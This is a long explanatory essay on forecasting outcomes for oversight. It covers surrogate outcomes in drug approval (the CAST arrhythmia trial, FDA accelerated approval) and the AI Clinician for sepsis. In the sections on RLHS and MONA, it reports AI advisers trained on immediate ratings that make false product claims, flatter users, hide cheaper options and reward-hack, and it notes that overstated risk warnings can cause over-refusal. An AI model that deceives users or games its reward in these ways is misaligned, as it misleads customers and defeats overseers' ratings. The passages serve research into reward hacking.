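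Surprisingly, deliberately poor advice helped almost as much as good advice. One question with unusual answers distorted the comparison, and without it forecasts improved by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. Even so, people may have benefited mainly from discussing the question or from having a plausible number to start from. An overseer can't conclude that an assistant's reasoning is sound just because they forecast better with its help.

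Predicting an experiment's results is closer to an overseer's task. University students who could question a chatbot based on GPT-4 predicted the results of a behavioural experiment significantly more accurately than students who could not. In the same research, GPT-4's own forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts, so the students might have been even more accurate if they had copied the chatbot's forecasts.

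Both experiments used models that are now outdated, so the size of the gain probably is too. As models improve, it matters less whether an assistant helps people forecast better and more whether people can improve on the assistant's forecast. An overseer who overrides good forecasts as often as bad ones makes the decision worse.

### Whether forecasts change what gets approved

Researchers know much less about how forecasts affect decisions than about how accurate forecasts are. Evans and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether collecting forecasts changes what people do.

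An experiment that Bowen describes suggests that a correct estimate of one policy's effect can change people's support for another. Policymakers were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge, apparently because they expected the nudge to achieve much of what the tax would. When the researchers told them how little the nudge would achieve, support moved back towards the tax. The experiment measured only what policymakers said they would support.

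Asking for forecasts may also improve a policy before anyone makes a prediction. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, says on the Social Science Prediction Platform that discussing with policymakers which outcomes to ask about has been useful. Policymakers sometimes realize that their goals don't match what the policy is likely to affect, and they can then revise the policy.

Language models' forecast ranges could change which policies officials choose to try. Vivalt picked the top tenth of the effects in her sample first by the average forecast and then by the 90th percentile, the level that the result was forecast to have only a 10% chance of exceeding. Between 21% and 40% of the picks differed, depending on the model. Picking by the 90th percentile makes sense for a trial that officials can stop if it fails, but much less sense for a permanent policy. Some of the 90th percentiles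 are also high only because small experiments are expected to give noisy results.

Better evidence doesn't always lead to different choices. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), listed in the platform's *Example uses*, studied whether governments adopt what their own experiments have shown to work. American cities adopted the nudges they had tested in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Cities were much more likely to keep a nudge if they had tested it in a letter or message they already sent out than if it required a new one. Experts predicted the overall adoption rate roughly correctly. More accurate forecasts of the nudges' effects would probably have made little difference to what these cities adopted, because a forecast could not have given them better evidence than the experiment did.

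## Approving drugs before patients' survival is known

A doctor who misjudges a drug may lose the patient, so regulators usually want randomized experiments before they approve one. Even these may not show whether a drug helps patients live longer, because a trial that waits to count deaths may take years, and in the meantime an effective drug reaches nobody outside the trial. Researchers can get an earlier answer from a surrogate outcome, a measurement that doctors can take soon after treatment and that they expect to predict what happens to the patient later. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested one such expectation in the late 1980s, and the result surprised even the board monitoring the trial's safety.

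### Two drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack damages muscle, and damaged muscle often produces extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, doctors wanted to stop these beats because they weaken the circulation and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart no longer pumps. People who had them after a heart attack were also more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) observed in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often treated extra beats with drugs of this type.

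According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with existing heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1985 for a more dangerous arrhythmia than extra beats.

A US government health institute began the trial in June 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes an initial period in which doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient. Only patients whose extra beats responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favored the doctors' theory, since the drug had already worked on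 the extra beats of everyone who received it in the main trial.

The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients on a drug and 3.5% among those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

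A doctor could not have discovered from experience that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Someone who treated 20 such patients for ten months would see an average of 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without, and would blame a death on the heart attack. Non-fatal rhythm problems and new heart attacks would not have alerted the doctor either, because they were about equally common in the two groups.

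Investigators continued testing the third drug in the trial, moricizine, for another two years because it had not yet shown the same harm. They stopped that part early too, after more patients died on moricizine than on placebo.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what this case shows. Jeremy Howick has defended the standard reading, that doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman objects that drug companies had a financial interest in the theory about extra heartbeats and helped make it look better supported than it was. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence against reasoning about mechanisms, because some of the doctors' confidence came from the companies' promotion. But the patients' doctors had no way to tell the sound parts of the theory from the promotion.

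The trial may also have made doctors too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they wrongly applied the trial's findings in people with recent heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

### Paths that bypass the surrogate

The diagram shows how a drug can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths.

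```
            damaged heart muscle
               |            |
               v            v
 drug ---> extra beats ---> death
   |                          ^
   |                          |
   +----- other effects ------+
```

Doctors were thinking of the middle path, in which the drug reduces extra beats and this leads to fewer deaths. The arrows from the damaged muscle show another possible reason that extra beats and death are linked. Badly damaged hearts may produce more extra beats and also be more likely to fail. In that case, the beats are mainly a symptom, and suppressing them does little to prevent deaths.

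That would explain why the drugs did not help, but not why they did harm. The excess deaths mean the drugs must also have acted through the path at the bottom. Echt and colleagues did not know how. A common explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signals in the heart, which can be fatal when part of the heart muscle is short of blood. This would fit the finding that patients on the drugs had no more new heart attacks than the others but were less likely to survive them.

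The drug's total effect is the sum of the two paths:

total effect = (effect on surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + effect through other paths

Suppose extra beats caused 1 percentage point of the 3.5% risk of death, and the drugs removed four-fifths of them. Removing those beats would then lower the risk by 0.8 points. Since the risk actually rose by 4.8 points, the drugs' other effects must have added 5.6. A measurement of extra beats captures only the 0.8-point reduction, however accurate it is. Similarly, removing Macquarie Island's cats helped seabirds directly but harmed them through its effect on rabbits.

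In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for a surrogate: among patients with the same surrogate result, the outcome should not depend on which treatment they received. The arrhythmia drugs failed this test badly. But a regulator can apply it only by using earlier trials that measured the real outcome, and a new drug may have an effect that none of the earlier drugs had.

Cancer doctors face a similar problem with tumour shrinkage. Patients whose tumours shrink generally live longer than patients whose tumours don't, though some of them may have been healthier to begin with. A regulator needs to know whether drugs that shrink more tumours also extend life by more. Most analyses across cancer trials have found only a weak link between the two, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang,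 2026). A drug can shrink a tumour that soon grows back, or do enough damage elsewhere to cancel the benefit.

### Approval on condition of a later trial

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate if the company then runs a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit. Officials created this accelerated approval in response to the HIV epidemic, but most of the drugs approved this way have been for cancer. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", so the FDA has to forecast whether patients will benefit.

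The evidence for that forecast is often weak. Du and colleagues counted 230 accelerated approvals for cancer up to August 2025, of which 161 relied on trials without a comparison group. More than half of those 161 had fewer than 100 patients. Doctors can still credit the drug when a tumour shrinks in such a trial, because tumours seldom shrink by themselves. But patients live for very different lengths of time whatever treatment they get, so without a comparison group doctors can't tell how much of a patient's survival is due to the drug.

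In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) checked these forecasts by following 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one use, for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). The other 7 had no results yet. The forecasts were correct for about half of the approvals with results.

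A drug may have a benefit that its trial fails to show. In slower cancers, patients in the comparison group often go on to other effective treatments, which can hide a difference in survival. But the FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least 9 were converted without having been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives. In most of the 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, the FDA confirmed one surrogate with another. It relied on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, for 21 and on tumour response alone for 7. Another 19 rested on survival, and one drug kept its approval despite a negative trial.

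Liu and colleagues also report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. Some of this improvement is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2013 could be counted even if the FDA took ten years to withdraw it, while one approved in 2017 could be counted only if the FDA withdrew it within about six.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers a longer period, from 1992 to 2022, with similar results. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 showed that patients lived longer. The drugs in those trials took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.70 years for the others. A long wait for confirmation is therefore a mild warning, a point also made in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

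The lung cancer drug Zepzelca stayed approved for more than six years on the basis of a wrong forecast. The FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in people whose small cell lung cancer had grown despite chemotherapy. In a later trial of 724 patients, median survival was 8.7 months for those who took Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026.

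Zepzelca still had benefits. It caused severe side effects in 35% of patients, compared with 64% for chemotherapy, and some patients might reasonably accept a possible loss of survival in exchange for that. The drug also keeps a separate approval, granted in 2025, for use with an immunotherapy drug earlier in the disease. It did lengthen survival there, so its benefit has to be forecast separately for each use.

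### The years gained by not waiting

The main argument for the programme is that people with advanced cancer can't wait for a perfect trial. The FDA says that accelerated approval has brought life-saving cancer drugs to patients a median of 3.1 years earlier. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which also criticizes slow withdrawals, credits the programme with some of the most important recent cancer drugs, including pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack melanoma and lung cancer.

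Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much longer patients lived because of this early access. They studied 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. About 178,700 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, received one of these drugs before the FDA had confirmed or withdrawn its approval. Together they gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or about five months each.

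Hardly anyone gained five months, though. Three approvals produced 68% of the total. Of the 90 approvals, 41 added no life, 35 added less than about six months per patient, 10 added more, and 4 shortened lives. An overseer would think the programme mediocre if they counted correct approvals, but worthwhile if they counted years of life, because of a few exceptional drugs. Nobody knew beforehand which drugs those would be. Refusing all 90 until the final results were in would have spared many people a useless treatment, but the patients on those three drugs would have lost some 52,000 years of life.

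These numbers come from a model in which Naci and colleagues assumed that Medicare patients benefited as much as trial participants, who are often younger and fitter. They counted no survival benefit for a drug if nobody had measured its effect on survival, and they left out side effects. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American health economists commonly treat $100,000 to $150,000 per year as good value, so the money might have saved more lives elsewhere.

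In *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway*, To, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more enthusiastic. They found that, in ordinary practice before the drugs' benefits were confirmed, patients had better outcomes with most of the drugs than with existing treatments. Three of the four authors work for the drug company Genentech. More importantly, doctors chose who received the new drugs, so those patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected how long they lived. People trusted the arrhythmia drugs because of evidence with the same weakness, which only a randomized trial exposed.

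### How well doctors and investigators predict

The FDA would need surrogates less if doctors could reliably tell which drugs would help. In 2017 Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar reviewed 48 studies of how much benefit and harm clinicians expect from treatments, scans and screening. The studies covered about 13,000 clinicians. Most clinicians correctly estimated only 3 of 28 benefits and 9 of 69 harms. They erred in both directions, but more often towards optimism. Where the studies recorded the direction of error, most clinicians overestimated 7 of 22 benefits and underestimated 2. For harms, they underestimated 20 of 58 and overestimated 3.

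The right answers in these studies were already in the medical literature, so the review measures what clinicians know more than how well they predict. Their errors are more troubling because they could have looked the answers up, but a reference table at the moment of decision might fix much of the problem. No such table exists for a new drug. Doctors would bring the same optimism to reviewing an AI's treatment proposals.

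In a study published in 2022, Benjamin, Kimmelman and colleagues asked lead investigators who had recently registered clinical trials how likely each trial was to succeed on its main outcome. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators did no better, also scoring 0.25, even though they knew more about their trials than almost anyone else.

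The investigators did know something about which trials would succeed, though that average doesn't show it. In pairs of one successful and one failed trial, they had assigned the higher probability to the successful one 76% of the time. They were too confident overall, which cancelled out this advantage. Only about one in six of the investigators approached had replied, and those who did may not be typical.

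An earlier study by the same group found the opposite problem when 137 oncologists predicted the results of other people's trials in their own specialty. Their average forecast was a 34% chance of success, close to the 40% that succeeded, but they could hardly tell the successes from the failures. Averaging their forecasts improved the score from 0.29 to 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. The number of trials was small, so they might have done better on other trials. Still, the result illustrates that averaging helps only when the individual forecasts contain some information.

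Doctors can usefully predict how long dying patients will live, although they are usually too hopeful. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont, 343 doctors predicted the survival of 468 patients they had referred to hospices. Only 20% of the predictions fell within a third of the actual survival time, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. A few patients who died almost at once inflate that figure, since a prediction of 30 days for someone who lives for 2 is off by a factor of 15. Paul Glare and colleagues, who combined 1,563 predictions from eight studies in 2003, found a milder bias, with a median prediction of 42 days and a median survival of 29. Patients whom doctors expected to live longer generally did, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

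Predicting survival is only a state forecast, but it still affects whether a treatment is worth approving. A drug that causes a month of nausea before it helps may be right for someone with 42 days left but pointless for someone with 29.

Doctors in Christakis and Lamont's study predicted survival less accurately for patients they had known longer, perhaps because they found it harder to be pessimistic about them. Asking a colleague who has never met the patient may therefore help.

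### What a duty to check achieves

The arrhythmia trial happened because a public institute chose to pay for it, two years after flecainide went on sale. Accelerated approval is meant to make such trials compulsory, so that regulators don't rely on a wrong forecast indefinitely.

How quickly harmful drugs are withdrawn can determine whether early approval does more good than harm. Suppose ten drugs receive early approval and 1,000 people a year take each of them. One drug adds a year to each patient's life, and each of the other nine shortens it by a tenth of a year. If trials reveal this after three years and the nine are withdrawn immediately, early access has added 3,000 years of life and removed 2,700. If the nine stay on sale for six years, the regulator's forecasts are no worse, but the loss doubles to 5,400 years. The gain is still 3,000, because the good drug would have won ordinary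 approval after three years anyway.

Approving a drug makes it harder to test. Patients who can get it from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else. Companies therefore often run the confirmatory trial in people at an earlier stage of the disease. In 30 of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, the final approval was for a different use from the original. This may bring a good drug to more people, but it doesn't test the prediction behind the first approval, that the drug would help the original group of patients live longer.

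A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their progress every 180 days, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug that fails. Previously, a company that refused to give up an approval could demand a public hearing.

Two withdrawals in September 2026 suggest why starting the trial early matters. OncLive's *FDA Withdraws Indication for Adagrasib Plus Cetuximab* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its approval of a colorectal cancer treatment after a trial found that it improved neither survival nor the time before the cancer grew. That trial was already running when the FDA approved the combination in June 2024, so the mistaken approval lasted a little over two years. The mistaken approval of Zepzelca lasted more than six. A first trial, which combined a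 lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, failed within months of the approval, but the FDA kept the approval in place while the company organized a second trial. That trial produced conclusive results in June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval less than four months later. Most of the delay came from waiting for conclusive results, and a faster withdrawal procedure can't shorten that wait.

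Many accelerated approvals have yet to be either confirmed or withdrawn. Of the 161 that Du and colleagues traced to trials without a comparison group, the FDA had converted 71 to regular approval and withdrawn 23 by August 2025, leaving 67 unresolved. China, which adopted a similar system later, had withdrawn only 2 of 105, but 78 were still waiting for confirmation, so the low number of withdrawals is not evidence of better foresight. The FDA reports that in 2025 it granted accelerated approval for eight new cancer uses and converted twelve earlier ones.

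The duty to check a drug's benefit also loses its force once the FDA grants regular approval. In the American Association for Cancer Research's article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff warns that the agency then finds it harder to get further trials finished or to remove a drug. A regulator that converts an accelerated approval to a regular one based on a second surrogate gives up the means of finding out whether either surrogate predicted survival.

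The FDA recommends in draft guidance that randomized cancer trials plan to analyse deaths for safety, even when they use another measure to judge whether the drug works. This would help because a trial too small to prove that a drug extends life may still be large enough to reveal a harm like the one from encainide and flecainide.

If testing continues after a regulator refuses a drug, follow-up can also show that the refusal was wrong. In September 2026 the FDA indicated that early data on a lung cancer drug called I-DXd would not support accelerated approval, and its makers dropped their plans to seek it (Fidler, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*). If a later trial shows that the drug extends life, the FDA will be able to estimate how much life patients lost because of the delay.

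## Showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate an AI's advice

Developers who train an AI on ratings need thousands of them quickly, so they usually ask people to rate a reply right after reading it. A shopper who is told that a television has everything they wanted will give the reply a high rating, because they can't check the claim until the television arrives.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to collect feedback that takes outcomes into account without waiting for them to happen. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what the user will do with the AI's advice and what will happen as a result. The evaluator sees the prediction before rating the advice.

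### Foresight value and hindsight value

The foresight value of a piece of advice is how well the user expects things to go after hearing it. The hindsight value is how well a separate simulator of the world predicts they will go. Both are averages over possible outcomes, weighted by the user's probabilities in the first case and the simulator's in the second. If developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the AI can't change the simulator's predictions the way it can change the user's beliefs by what it tells them.

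For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), but none of the three on sale has it. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the adviser falsely claims that one of the televisions is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure that it is, the customer's expected score from buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

| What the adviser tells the customer | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
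|---|---|---|---|
| None of them is 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One of them is 8K (false) | Buys it | 0.9 | −1 |

The false claim earns 0.9 more reward than the truth when training uses foresight ratings, but 1 less when it uses hindsight ratings. Milder exaggeration also raises foresight ratings, because each extra percentage point of confidence adds 0.02 to the value the customer expects.

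### A shopping adviser with hidden product details

Liang and colleagues tested this on small language models that helped customers choose between three products. Each product had a price and eight features, and the model's information about a feature could be positive, negative or missing. Customers couldn't see the features and had to ask the model about them.

True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed an 8K television. Two 8K sets cost $1,438 and $1,860, and a third set cost $1,010 but had no stated resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. An adviser trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 set was 8K, and the customer bought it. An adviser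 trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set.

A larger language model played the customer, the simulator and the evaluator. It talked to the advisers of two shops, decided what to buy and then picked the shop with the better service. In the hindsight version, it was shown whether its purchase met the requirement before it picked a shop. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each adviser.

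As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Both are measured on a scale from −1 to 1, and one adviser finished with 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for utility. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of its customers bought the wrong thing. On average, its customers would have been better off buying nothing. The same model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for utility. Advisers on restaurants and online courses followed the same pattern.

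The effects extended beyond shopping. On tests of whether a model makes things up, average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training on hindsight ratings.

### Two hundred customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one shopping task with one of two advisers. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

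| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A shop that surveyed customers at the end of each chat could not have told the two advisers apart. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the adviser trained on hindsight, but not for the other.

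This is good evidence that training on hindsight produces a better adviser, but it doesn't test whether a simulated outcome helps a person judge a proposal, because the evaluator during training was a language model and the 200 participants learned the real outcome rather than a simulated one. The participants also had nothing of their own at stake.

The researchers checked whether the language model was a fair substitute for people. In all ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, it preferred the same shop as the majority. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals. Language models seem much worse at predicting one person's judgement. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models predicting individual evaluators' choices scored an average of 0.45 on one set of questions and 0.50 on another, where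 random choice would score 0.33. Giving the models examples of the evaluator's earlier judgements raised the scores only to 0.48 and 0.51.

### Outcomes that people miss

Hindsight training can still reward an adviser for hiding a better option. In a case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost $950 and $770, but the adviser trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only match. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable. The utility was 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer had no way of knowing that a suitable model cost $180 less.

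As with a wrong refusal, the evaluator doesn't see what would have happened otherwise. Simulation has an advantage over real experience here because it can also show the results of purchases the customer didn't make. When Liang and colleagues gave the evaluator full information, satisfaction and utility rose together. An overseer might therefore learn more from seeing an action's simulated result next to the result of refusing it.

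People can also live through a bad outcome without recognizing it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over personal decisions, received more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted on the advice against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message the AI had drafted. Part of that difference arises because the signs the researchers used to identify these cases often included regret. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Waiting longer for their feedback wouldn't help unless something had shown them the mistake.

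Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected real ratings at two points. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot's answer, then prompted them again when an email on a similar topic suggested they might have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

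The result is in the same direction as the shopping study's, but the evidence is weak. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and an email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and it barely did (p = 0.045). There was also no comparison group to show how much ratings fall when people just reconsider an answer.

### The case against feedback from outcomes

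Farquhar and colleagues respond to RLHS in their paper on MONA, a method that keeps outcomes out of the rating. They accept that RLHS addresses sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and that MONA does not solve this one-step reward hack. But they object that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, gives the AI a reason to prepare multi-step reward hacks. When they computed approval by having a frozen model play out the rest of a task, reward hacking returned.

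Suppose an AI helps a client choose a benchmark for judging investments, and later recommends a fund. It could suggest a benchmark that almost any fund would beat, or exaggerate the fund's prospects.

| What the AI does | MONA, with the client's forecast as approval | Rating after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an easy benchmark | Gains nothing from the fund's later success | Gains, because the fund beats the benchmark |
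| Exaggerates the fund's prospects | Gains, because the client expects more | Gains nothing if the simulation is accurate |

The two sets of experiments are compatible. In the shop, the adviser handled a single purchase and couldn't alter the product details, so it had little opportunity for a multi-step hack. The played-out approval was a score, and no person looked at the result. Someone who watched a simulated episode might notice a suspicious step that the score ignored, but this wouldn't protect against hacks people can't recognize, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

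Developers could combine the methods by using hindsight for consequences that arrive before the AI acts again and forecasts for later ones. The customer's purchase would count towards the immediate reward, but the overseer would still have to predict whether the advice would be good for the customer's finances over the next ten years. Even then, the AI could steer the customer into completing a hack.

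Overseers could also practice on old cases with simulated outcomes, then rate new proposals without seeing any outcome. Approval would still be a forecast, as MONA requires, and the overseers might become harder to fool. It is uncertain how much they would learn, since practice in simulated markets improved people's results without seeming to improve their understanding. No published experiment seems to have tried either combination.

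Farquhar and colleagues think that foresight feedback, combined with other methods that catch single-step hacks, will be safer for AI systems far more capable than people. That seems right for an agent that acts over weeks and can influence how people measure its success. Flattery and false claims are the more immediate danger from an adviser that answers one question about a product, and hindsight training has reduced both in experiments.

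### How accurate the simulator has to be

In the shop, even a fairly poor simulator led to much better results than immediate ratings. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the adviser's own small one, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Immediate ratings resulted in a utility of −0.71.

The television example suggests why. If the simulator wrongly reports a suitable purchase with probability q, the false claim scores q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 on average, and the truth scores 0. The truth therefore scores higher on average whenever the simulator is right more than half the time.

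A long causal chain weakens this advantage. Suppose each link in the simulation has an independent 10% chance of an error that turns a good result into a bad one, or the reverse. After k links, the probability that the simulated result is right exceeds the probability that it is wrong by 0.8ᵏ. This difference is 0.8 after one link, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Training could still detect a difference this small, but it would need many more simulated cases.

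Simulator errors that always go the same way are more dangerous than random ones. Liang and colleagues argue that an AI has no incentive to influence a simulator's mistakes, since its replies don't affect them. But training can still reward the AI for advice that looks better because of those mistakes. If the simulator wrongly treats every television from one brand as 8K, training will reward the AI for recommending that brand, and rerunning the simulation will repeat the mistake.

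Developers also have to decide how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach those of an evaluator who sees the entire future as the simulated period gets longer. Their bound on the remaining error, as a share of the largest possible difference in value, is

γᴺ⁺¹

where N is the number of simulated steps and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With one step a day and γ = 0.99, a 30-day simulation could miss up to 73% of that difference, and getting below 10% takes about 230 days. This is a worst case, but the proof assumes that the simulation itself is accurate. Simulating further ahead leaves out less of the future but allows more errors to build up. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture complicated causes over a long period.

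*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates much longer chains of events. Given a piece of advice, a language model predicts what events might follow, then what might follow from those. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timescale (days, months or years). It then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and uses these descriptions to revise the advice.

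This improved results by more than 20% on 100 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to indirect harm. On three existing safety benchmarks, the revised answers beat those from competing methods more than 70% of the time on average. These tests measure whether an answer seems safer, which it can do by warning against things that would never happen. The system also keeps the events it rates as most likely and most severe, so its warnings will tend to overstate the risk (the optimizer's curse), and an overseer who takes them at face value will refuse too much.

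Researchers have tested more directly how well simulators reproduce people's behavior in a conversation. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user with real records of five AI researchers working with coding agents. When a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two-thirds of the time. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to reduce such errors. Several language models replay a conversation from a written description of the user, a judge compares the replays with what the user did, and another model rewrites the description to fix the differences. Developers can repeat this easily because they already have the real conversation.

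For a chain of events lasting years, they have nothing comparable, and no published study seems to have checked a simulator of this kind against what actually happened. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the data are scarce because long-term studies are hard to run on a large scale, and so much else happens in people's lives that researchers struggle to trace an effect to one feature of a model. The results also usually arrive after developers have finished the model. Denton's team cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. A simulator checked only against the early results could have passed while missing the later loss of expertise.

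Developers might use an earlier measurement as a surrogate for the delayed outcome, as companies that recommend videos and posts online have tried to do. These companies first chose content to get clicks, then found that clicks often didn't reflect people's longer-term interests. Many switched to measuring whether users kept coming back, but Denton and colleagues point out that people may also return because they are addicted.

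## Doctors judging an AI's treatment proposals, with and without explanations

Doctors who use an AI to help choose a treatment rarely see a simulated outcome. Developers are more likely to give them an explanation, hoping it will help them accept good proposals and reject bad ones. Researchers have repeatedly tested this on treatment decisions for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year, and about a fifth of them die.

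When sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure, doctors give intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off circulation to the fingers or gut. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient. The doctor sees the blood pressure respond within the hour but learns only days or weeks later whether the patient survives, and blood pressure can be a misleading guide to survival. In a trial published in 2004, a drug called 546C88 raised blood pressure in patients with septic shock, but 59% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo.

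### How the AI Clinician learned from old records

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. Such systems usually learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with dying patients, so this one learned from records of doctors' past treatment decisions. The records covered 17,083 patients from intensive care units in Boston (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023).

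The developers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 groups. They divided the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 combinations. The program then estimated how often patients in one group moved to each of the others after each combination. Survival for 90 days earned 100 points and death cost 100, and the program worked backwards from these endings:

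value of a dose = sum over next groups of (chance of moving there × value of the best dose there)

Suppose a low dose gives a patient a 70% chance of moving to a group worth 60 points and a 30% chance of moving to one worth −20. The low dose is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. If the chances are even with a high dose, it is worth 20, and the AI recommends the low one. (The real system also gave later rewards slightly less weight.)

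These estimates are only as reliable as the records. In an invented example, 100 patients look the same in the records, but half have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that nobody wrote down. Doctors mostly give the high dose to those with mottled skin.

| | Deaths with the high dose | Deaths with the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
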